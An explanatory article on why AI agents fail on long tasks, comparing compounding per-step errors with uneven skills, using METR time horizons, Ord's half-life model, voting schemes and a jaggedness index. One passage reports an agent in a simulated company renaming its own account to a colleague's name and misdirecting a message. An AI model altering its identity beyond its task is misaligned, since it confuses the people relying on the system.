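# Why AI agents fail on long tasks: small repeated errors or uneven skills

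## Long tasks and the two explanations of why agents fail at them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and receiving their results. A step is one action and the reasoning behind it, such as deciding which test to run and running it. Agents complete short tasks much more often than long ones, and researchers disagree about why.

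In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked why an agent that can do a task that takes a person a full working day cannot do a two-day task, which looks like one such day after another. He proposed that the agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in every minute of the work, but he gave up this explanation in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

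The definition of a long task explains part of the puzzle. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, supplies most of the measurements in this debate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So in Ord's question about two days of work, Tuesday's work has to depend on Monday's. Tuesday's work need not be any harder, but agents still fail more on longer tasks.

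### How METR measures a time horizon

Task length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, so T50 is its horizon at a 50% success rate and T80 is its horizon at 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

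Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, most in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

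To get those times, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, who spent 2,529 hours in all attempting the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings. Each agent then tried each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and every run counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeded if it reached a threshold that the researchers had set at human performance.

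The last stage is a curve. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve, to success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale every doubling of length takes up the same distance, so the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from four hours to eight. With natural logarithms their formula comes to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the term in brackets is 1 and p is one half, so h is T50. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. If β is 1, an agent succeeds at a task a quarter as long as its T50 with probability 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, so its T80 is a quarter of its T50. METR found close to this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, with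 a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that T80 was four to six times shorter than T50, so an agent that sometimes manages a hard task may still be unreliable on a moderate one.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is ambiguous. The agent might always complete half of those tasks and never the other half, or it might complete each of them on half of its attempts. METR says the truth is somewhere in between, and the fitted curve would look the same in either case. METR does not report T99, although much of the argument about agents concerns success rates that high. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

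### The values in 2026

Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's T50 estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators, cites 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came between the last two. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a T50 of at least 16 hours. The same model's T80 is much shorter, between three and four hours; the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

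The "at least" reflects a warning METR posted alongside the new entry that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The method brackets a model between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the strongest models could not do. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to fix an upper bound. METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from about 5 hours to 66. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that their human times are more often guesses. METR had anticipated some of this and in January raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged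 set as nearly saturated.

A larger revision followed on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

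Outside statisticians have checked METR's older numbers, with mixed results. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times instead. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people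 would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time shifts by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend seems more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

METR's hours measure how long tasks take people who are new to them, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. Naam estimates a T80 of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. For work inside the AI companies, he estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google.

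Success falls with length in that setting too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents in October 2026 succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. The estimated rates vary much more by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The dispute is over how length and type of work are connected.

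### The two explanations

The first explanation is small repeated errors. Each step has a small chance of going wrong, so the chance of getting every step right shrinks as a task gets longer. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still be likely to make one somewhere in a long task.

The rival explanation is that agents have uneven skills. An agent is very good at some kinds of steps and bad at others, so a longer task is more likely to include a step it cannot do.

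Each explanation has its own vocabulary. People who favour small repeated errors talk about per-step reliability, the probability that an agent gets a step right given that it got the earlier ones right, and they count it in nines. A reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. People who favour uneven skills call an agent's capability jagged, meaning its strengths and weaknesses differ far more than a human's do. A skill gap is a kind of step that the agent fails all or most of the time, however often it tries.

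If an agent mistypes a file name once in every few hundred commands, then when it tries the same job again it will probably get past the place where it slipped. An agent that cannot tell when a client's two requirements contradict each other may write flawless code for hours, but it will go wrong at the same place on every attempt. Both agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Real agents presumably have both problems to some degree, and the disagreement is over which one limits their performance on long tasks.

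### Where the dispute came from

A podcast brought the talk of nines to a wide audience. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two AI researchers, Douglas, who had worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken, of Anthropic. Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not keep working on a task for hours or weeks. Douglas disagreed and said the obstacle was "more about nines of reliability". A model that cannot chain tasks together with a high enough probability of success, he argued, will not amount to an agent. He expected something like a sudden improvement when a somewhat larger model brought the extra nine.

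Bricken drew a parallel with benchmarks. If an answer counts as right only when the model gets all of its last five tokens (fragments of text) right, the probabilities of getting each token right multiply, and an ability that has been improving steadily can seem to appear suddenly.

Patel objected that losing reliability over a chain of tasks was what people meant by difficulty with long tasks. Douglas agreed, but said the problem was the success rate on each individual task. Using his figures, ten tasks in a row all succeed about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. He also complained that hardly anyone had studied this properly, and he wanted tests that grouped tasks by whether they took minutes, hours or days and measured success at each scale. METR published something very similar about a year later.

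METR at first leaned toward the same explanation of its results. Its summary of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that agents often seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skills or knowledge for single steps.

Douglas and Bricken, by then colleagues at Anthropic, returned to the podcast in May 2025, and Patel asked whether the need for extra nines of reliability still held agents back. Douglas said that his earlier description was, in retrospect, "probably not what's limiting them". He now pointed to a lack of context, trouble with complex changes across many files, and the scope of the task. He thought models could handle great intellectual complexity in a focused problem but struggled when the work was amorphous or required a lot of discovery. He then gave a simpler test, saying that models are pretty good at tasks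 with a good feedback loop and struggle without one.

He used "feedback loop" mainly to mean a clean training signal. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, had worked best where a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a program that must pass its tests. That would leave models strong in checkable work and weaker elsewhere, which is close to the idea of uneven skills. The match isn't perfect, because an agent may have every skill it needs but lack context that a colleague would have. It will still fail repeatedly, much like an agent with a skill gap.

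Bricken disagreed. "I still think that it's the nines of reliability," he said in the same conversation. He pointed out that people who prompt a model well, or build the right software around it, get far more sophisticated work from it than the average user expects, which suggests that the model has the ability but doesn't show it reliably. Later in the interview, he argued that real tasks allow an enormous range of actions, and that much of the job is getting the model to focus on the reasonable ones. But he also called the distribution of what agents could do "pretty wonky", and said they could already save a person a whole day by writing boilerplate website code.

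Andrej Karpathy, who had led the self-driving team at Tesla, also discussed nines in an interview with Patel, in October 2025. He called the road from an impressive demonstration to a dependable product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Karpathy's nines describe how often a whole product works, while those in Douglas's original argument describe how reliable each step in a task is. A product could be unreliable because it fails at random or because it always fails in certain situations, so Karpathy's phrase fits either explanation.

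### Why the answer matters

Developers who blame small repeated errors will try to lower the error rate everywhere, and can expect this to help on every kind of long task. When errors are rare, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at the same overall success rate. Developers who instead blame skill gaps have to find the gaps first. In 2025, Patel asked whether someone would have to build a special training environment for every skill and spend a decade working through them. Douglas treated this as a question of efficiency. In his view, detailed guidance from people teaches a model faster but is expensive, while a model with enough computing power and a good enough final reward will eventually learn on its own.

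The two explanations also call for different tests. An error that occurs once in a thousand steps will usually not appear in a few runs of a short task, so a test for small errors needs long chains of easy steps, repeated many times. A test for skill gaps needs tasks of equal length that call for different abilities.

If an agent fails at long jobs because of small slips, its users can split a job into short pieces and check each one, or run the whole job several times and keep a run that passes. These remedies do little about a skill gap, because the agent will fail at the same piece each time. It is then better to sort the work by kind, let the agent work at length on the kinds it does well, and give the rest to a person.

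## Small errors that add up over many steps

Suppose a task has N steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. The agent then gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and the whole task right with probability p^N. If p is 99%, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

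Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. If p^N = s, then N × ln(p) = ln(s), and so:

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% reliability per step has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. For an 80% chance of success, the three lengths are about 22, 223 and 2,231 steps. At either success rate, each extra nine of reliability lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer.

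When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the task length an agent has an even chance of completing is about 0.693 divided by its error rate. A small gain in reliability therefore adds more steps when p is already high. Going from 80% to 81% per step adds a fifth of a step, while going from 98% to 99% adds 35. Sinha and colleagues also worked out the slope of the curve, which is about 0.693/(1 − p)², so halving the error rate quadruples the number of steps that a further small gain adds.

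Progress can therefore look as if it is stalling when it isn't. If the length of task that an agent completes half the time doubles from 512 steps to 1,024, its per-step reliability has risen from 99.86% to 99.93%, a change that a test of single steps would hardly detect. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use the same agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. Her success rate cannot go above 100%, so each better model helps her less than the last. The other wants agents to do the longest tasks they can within a fixed tolerance for error, and he keeps benefiting as models improve.

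### From steps to task length

Two people would count the steps in fixing a bug differently. Ord avoided this problem in his 2025 paper by measuring progress through a task in minutes of human work. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is the same throughout the task. An hour's work then has the same chance of success however one divides it, whether as a single piece or as six ten-minute pieces.

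If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through work that takes a person T50, it has a 25% chance of getting through twice as much and 12.5% of getting through three times as much. For a task of length t:

success = 0.5^(t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so Ord called T50 the agent's half-life. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t/T50 = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32, so T80 is 0.32 times T50. As a rough check, three stretches of that length, each with an 80% chance of success, give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The other horizons are calculated the same way. The last column shows them for an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

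| Success rate | Share of T50 | Task length if T50 is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

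A constant hazard also means that an agent that has worked without fault for ten hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Ord remarked that this would be surprising for something that reasons, since one might expect it either to learn from the work so far or to become confused by it.

### The evidence in 2025

Ord used METR's published results and ran no new experiment. He drew exponential curves over the success rates of six agents and compared them by eye with METR's S-shaped curves. The exponential curves fit better for some agents and worse for others, and he judged them about as good overall. He counted it in their favor that they have one adjustable number instead of two, but he said that someone should test the fit formally.

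Ord also checked the constant hazard against one model's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts a T80 of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Other models' measured T80s fall further below the prediction. A constant hazard makes T80 about a third of T50, while METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. It would also put Claude Mythos Preview's T80 above 5 hours instead of between 3 and 4. Ord later dropped the constant hazard, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data.

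METR found that T50 had been doubling every 212 days and T80 every 213, with a margin of error of about 40 days on the first figure. Ord pointed out in the 2025 paper, without assuming a constant hazard rate, that if an agent's hazard rate falls by some factor at every point in a task, every horizon grows by that factor. No other change to the hazard rate lengthens every horizon by the same factor, so newer agents seem to fail less throughout a task, and not just at the beginning or the end. The evidence covers only two success rates, though, and neither is close to 99%.

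People's success rates did not follow the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. But the data also mixed people of different ability, and a group's success rate declines more slowly than any one person's, because the people who still succeed on the longest tasks are mostly the best ones. Ord warned that mixing easier and harder tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

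Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the exponential curve on a different set of tasks from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve partly by writing programs. They took 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 of the problems and measured each problem's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. They then grouped problems of similar length and averaged the results. For the models with the best coverage, the curve typically accounted for 92% of the variation between groups.

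The fit is good, but averaging removes much of the scatter that could have counted against the exponential curve. Holmes and Schmitt also caution that a Project Euler problem often depends on one correct mathematical idea rather than a long chain of steps. The curve can apparently fit reasonably well even where accumulated errors are unlikely to be the cause of failure.

### Four premises

The compounding formula assumes that every step is necessary, all steps are equally likely to fail, failures are independent, and the agent never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues explicitly adopted the last three as simplifications. How well each assumption holds depends on the task.

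In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, all of them necessary, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length and, if errors compound, roughly squares the success rate. An agent with 99% reliability per move would solve the 6-disk puzzle 53% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the 10-disk puzzle about 3 times in 100,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real models. The leading models of the time did well up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped sharply to zero.

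Ordinary tasks can tolerate more mistakes. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash can open ten wrong files before the right one and still fix it just as well. N should therefore count only the steps where a mistake is fatal, and there may be only a few. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, the two that mattered were the renaming and the misdirected message.

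The steps in that run also aren't equally risky, since an agent has little chance of going wrong on its eightieth turn of waiting. When risks differ, the chance of success is the product of each step's separate probability of success, p1 × p2 × … × pN, and tasks with the same overall chance can have very different problems. A task with 99 steps at 99.99% and one step at 50% succeeds about half the time, and so does a task with 69 steps at 99%. Cutting the error rate tenfold on every step except the one at 50% would raise the second task's success rate to 93% but leave the first task's at about half.

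Wang and colleagues had Claude, an AI model, read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find where errors occurred. The mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. If mistakes were rare and equally likely at every step, they would typically come near the middle. A constant risk could put the typical mistake at 18% only if it were so high that just 2% or 3% of runs avoided a mistake altogether. The mistakes probably look somewhat earlier than they are, because a failing agent may keep going long after its mistake, which lengthens the run.

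*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured the accuracy of every step instead, and found that it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The two results are compatible, since an agent can make its decisive mistake early and then keep getting less accurate. This happens partly because models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors.

Reliability can decline even when the steps are all of one kind. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one by one. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. If they had stayed at 99% accuracy per step, their chance of making no errors would have fallen to 50% at 69 steps. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 steps. The researchers did not allow the models to reason before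 answering, so the test shows that accuracy per step may not stay constant, but not how far current agents would get.

Errors at different steps are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose that an agent misunderstands its instructions in half of its runs, and is 98% reliable per step in those runs and 100% reliable in the others. Its average reliability is 99% per step, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of success at 69 steps. It would actually succeed 62% of the time, because many of its errors occur in runs that an earlier error has already caused to fail. METR's data show a similar pattern at the level of whole tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

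*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula with 23,392 attempts by ten models and finds that success falls faster than predicted, from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones. The paper attributes this to agents tending to persist in an error once they have made it. But in the compounding model a single error ruins the task, so further errors cannot lower the success rate. For success to fall faster than p^N, the risk of a first error at each step has to be higher in longer tasks. The paper has some evidence of this: one model, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of the longest. However, the longer tasks may have been harder from the start. Average success also stops falling between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), which would be impossible if the tasks differed only in their number of equally risky steps.

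A coding agent can run its tests, see a failure and correct a typing mistake, so the premise that agents never repair an error is false in such cases. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Its reliability per step is then effectively 99.9% instead of 99%, and the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. The formula still works if p means the probability that a step ends up right, after any correction. Ord took the apparent fit of his curve as a hint that agents in 2025 were not very good at correcting their own errors.

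Developers can also build the correction in from outside. Meyerson and colleagues split the Towers of Hanoi into single moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

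1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million moves. The 20-disk Towers of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of getting them all right would be 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The researchers' system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models.

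This is the best demonstration that small repeated errors can be the only obstacle on some tasks, but it depends on conditions that most work does not meet. Someone must know the steps in advance, and at every step the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any one wrong answer. Voting removes chance errors but makes a skill gap worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead reduces its chance of being right to 16%.

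### What another nine costs

To raise its success rate from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length, an agent needs a hazard rate ten times lower, which under Ord's model makes its T50 ten times longer. A tenfold increase in the time horizon is about 3.3 doublings. That would take about 23 months at one doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, or about 13 months if horizons doubled every four months.

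An agent with a T50 of eight hours completes a working day's task half the time. Reaching 99% on the same task would take another 6.1 doublings of T50, or about three and a half years at the slower pace and two years at the faster one. Karpathy said that every nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. On this model, every nine also takes about the same amount of time, as long as horizons keep doubling steadily.

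On this account, progress should be smooth, although it may not look smooth to someone with one particular job in mind. As the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from almost zero to 37% to 90%. The formula describes an agent with a single number, whatever the kind of work, so an agent's horizons in accounting and programming should be equal and grow together. OpenAI's estimates for its own agents are hard to reconcile with this, because they vary widely with the type of research work. One can give each type of work its own hazard rate, but then one has to explain why the rates differ, and uneven skills are the obvious explanation.

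Even if the model is right, it does not explain why hazard rates should keep halving at regular intervals. Fogelson and colleagues propose that AI models' error rates fall as a power of the computation used to train them, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts errors by the same factor. Because developers have been increasing computation exponentially, errors fall exponentially over time and horizons grow exponentially.

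The same researchers estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times more training computation. At that rate, horizons would double only about once every two years, even if developers multiplied computation by ten every year. Most of the measured growth would have to come from something other than added computation, such as better algorithms or training data.

In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, Sourbut (2026) thinks the exponential growth in time horizons comes mostly from data. He treats a task's length as a rough count of the separate demands it makes, and the hazard rate as the share of such demands that an agent cannot yet meet. An agent that has seen many similar problems in training will rarely go badly wrong, while one that has seen only a few vaguely similar ones may well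 get stuck. If the share of unmet demands falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and developers increase that data exponentially, horizons grow exponentially. Sourbut admits he cannot say why the relationship should be a power law, and he expects growth to slow when developers can no longer expand data and computation so quickly.

Exponential growth could also come from developers fixing the most common errors first. If they eliminate the kinds of error behind half of the remaining failures with each new model, the hazard rate halves and the horizon doubles. This works only if rare errors are no harder to find and fix than common ones. That seems optimistic, since rare errors take more testing to notice.

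Some people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* gives two common arguments. One is that a superintelligence would, on some definitions, have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In the compounding model, an infinite horizon requires an error rate of exactly zero or perfect repair of errors. The other is that longer tasks differ less in difficulty, so moving from one month to two should be easier than moving from one minute to two. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest the opposite in the range they could measure, since gains became harder beyond about 30 minutes.

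Sourbut's theory uses the same arithmetic as Ord's, but in it an agent fails when a task demands something the agent cannot do. If an agent can meet 98% of the demands in a field and a task makes 34 of those demands, chosen at random, the agent will be able to meet them all about half the time. The success rate across tasks falls with length as it would if the agent slipped on 2% of its steps, but the agent may succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another. Sourbut also expects that practice in software and mathematics will help agents little in areas such as medical discovery or handling physical objects, so under his model progress would differ between domains.

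## Missing and uneven skills

People who call AI jagged are borrowing the word from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group were given realistic assignments. Some used GPT-4 and others used no AI. The study had circulated as a working paper since September 2023.

About half of the consultants completed small assignments for planning a new shoe, 18 in all, including proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the assignments, worked 25% faster and earned higher marks from human graders. The other consultants worked on a brand strategy, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Of those without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction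 to prompting. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a retrospective from Harvard's D3, the research institute where several of the study's researchers work, reports that GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue buried in the interviews. Consultants tended to trust its analysis and reach the same wrong conclusion.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues meant both assignments to be about equally complex for a person. They therefore described AI's abilities as having a "jagged frontier": AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person, even within one piece of work. They had designed the brand assignment so that GPT-4 would need human guidance, and adjusted it in pretests, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. It also tested people working with AI, not AI working alone.

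Researchers have since used the word more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several things it has been used to describe, including larger models that do worse on certain benchmarks, accuracy that declines when a model reasons for longer, and performance that collapses as problems become more complex. As the Towers of Hanoi shows, accumulated errors can cause this kind of collapse even when the model isn't missing a skill. So a finding that a model is jagged may not be evidence of uneven skills in the sense used here.

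### An index of jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure jaggedness, which it defines by comparison with people. Human skills are uneven too, so a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the typical human pattern.

The calculation starts with a z-score for each task. This is the gap between the model's score x and the average human score μ, measured in standard deviations σ of the human scores:

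z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The researchers cut off z-scores at a limit, such as 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores over N tasks, where m is their average:

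J = √( ((z1 − m)² + (z2 − m)² + … + (zN − m)²) / N )

J is 0 if a model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (a 15-question mathematics exam for strong school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8%) | |
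| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 0.91 |

Two tasks cannot establish a trend, even though the newer model looks smoother. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, and it fell here because the visual puzzle score rose toward the other score. If we add a third task on which both models score two standard deviations below people, J instead rises from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, which makes the newer model look slightly more jagged.

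Both benchmarks also have a maximum score. A model that reached it on both would have a J of 0.47, so J would tend to fall as models approached full marks, whatever happened to their other skills. The human baselines differ too, since the exam compares models with mathematically able students and the puzzles compare them with people in general. Morris and colleagues call the example a simplified scenario and leave measuring real models to future research.

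Even with hundreds of tasks, J would reveal little about why agents fail at long ones, because it compares an agent's average score in each domain with human performance. An agent could match the average person in every domain, with a J of 0, and still fail at one kind of step that most long programming jobs include. Another agent could be very bad at visual puzzles, and so have a high J, but work reliably for days on programs that involve no images. The unevenness that matters on a long task is the variation in the agent's reliability across that task's steps.

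### Uneven steps inside one task

The compounding formula can allow for this if one groups the steps by kind:

success = r1^n1 × r2^n2 × … × rm^nm

Here r1 is the agent's reliability on the first kind of step, n1 is the number of times the task requires it, and so on for all m kinds. Suppose a programming job takes 60 edits, 30 test runs and 2 design decisions, and the agent's reliability is 99.9% on edits, 99.99% on test runs and 80% on design decisions. The agent gets all the edits right 94% of the time, all the test runs 99.7% of the time and both design decisions 64% of the time. It therefore completes the job 60% of the time, and most of its failures come from the 2 design decisions among the 92 steps.

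An overall success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures come from small errors across many steps or from weakness on a few. The three agents below all complete the same 100-step task 49.5% of the time. The uniform agent is equally reliable on every step, the lopsided agent is nearly perfect on every step but one, and the mixed agent is in between.

| | Uniform agent | Mixed agent | Lopsided agent |
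|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on 99 routine steps | 99.3% | 99.65% | 99.99% |
| Reliability on the remaining step | 99.3% | 70% | 50% |
| Success on the task | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Success if routine errors fall tenfold | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| Success if the remaining step becomes as reliable as the rest | 49.5% | 70% | 99% |
| Success if the task gains 100 routine steps | 24.5% | 35% | 49% |

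All 100 steps count as routine for the uniform agent. Adding enough routine work to double the task's length halves the uniform agent's success rate but lowers the lopsided agent's by half a percentage point.

But if the longer task has a second hard step as well as a second set of routine ones, the lopsided agent's success rate falls to 24.5%, the same as the uniform agent's. The two agents can therefore look identical as tasks get longer, so telling them apart requires knowing which kinds of steps were added.

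The two explanations of why agents fail are opposite ends of one scale, which runs from risk spread evenly over the steps to risk carried almost entirely by a few. An agent's position on the scale can be roughly measured by the share of its total risk that comes from its worst step, where total risk is the sum of −ln(r) over all steps. This share is 1% for the uniform agent, about half for the mixed agent and 99% for the lopsided agent. A complete skill gap is more extreme still, because an agent that always fails at a necessary step cannot complete the task, however reliable it is on the other steps.

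An agent's place on the scale also depends on how finely one divides the steps. Suppose that an agent writes 99% of functions correctly. Its errors might be random, or it might always fail at the one function in a hundred that has to handle time zones and write the rest correctly every time. If all functions count as one kind of step, this skill gap looks like an occasional random error. It becomes visible when functions that handle time zones are counted separately. Only repeated attempts at the same function can show whether the agent fails at it occasionally or every time.

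### Which skills could be missing

Uneven skills can make long tasks harder in two ways. A longer task may have more varied steps and so be more likely to include one the agent cannot do, as in Sourbut's theory. Long tasks may also require skills that short tasks hardly use. Under either explanation, length should do little harm when it adds only repetition, because an agent that can convert 50 files to a new format has the skills to convert 500.

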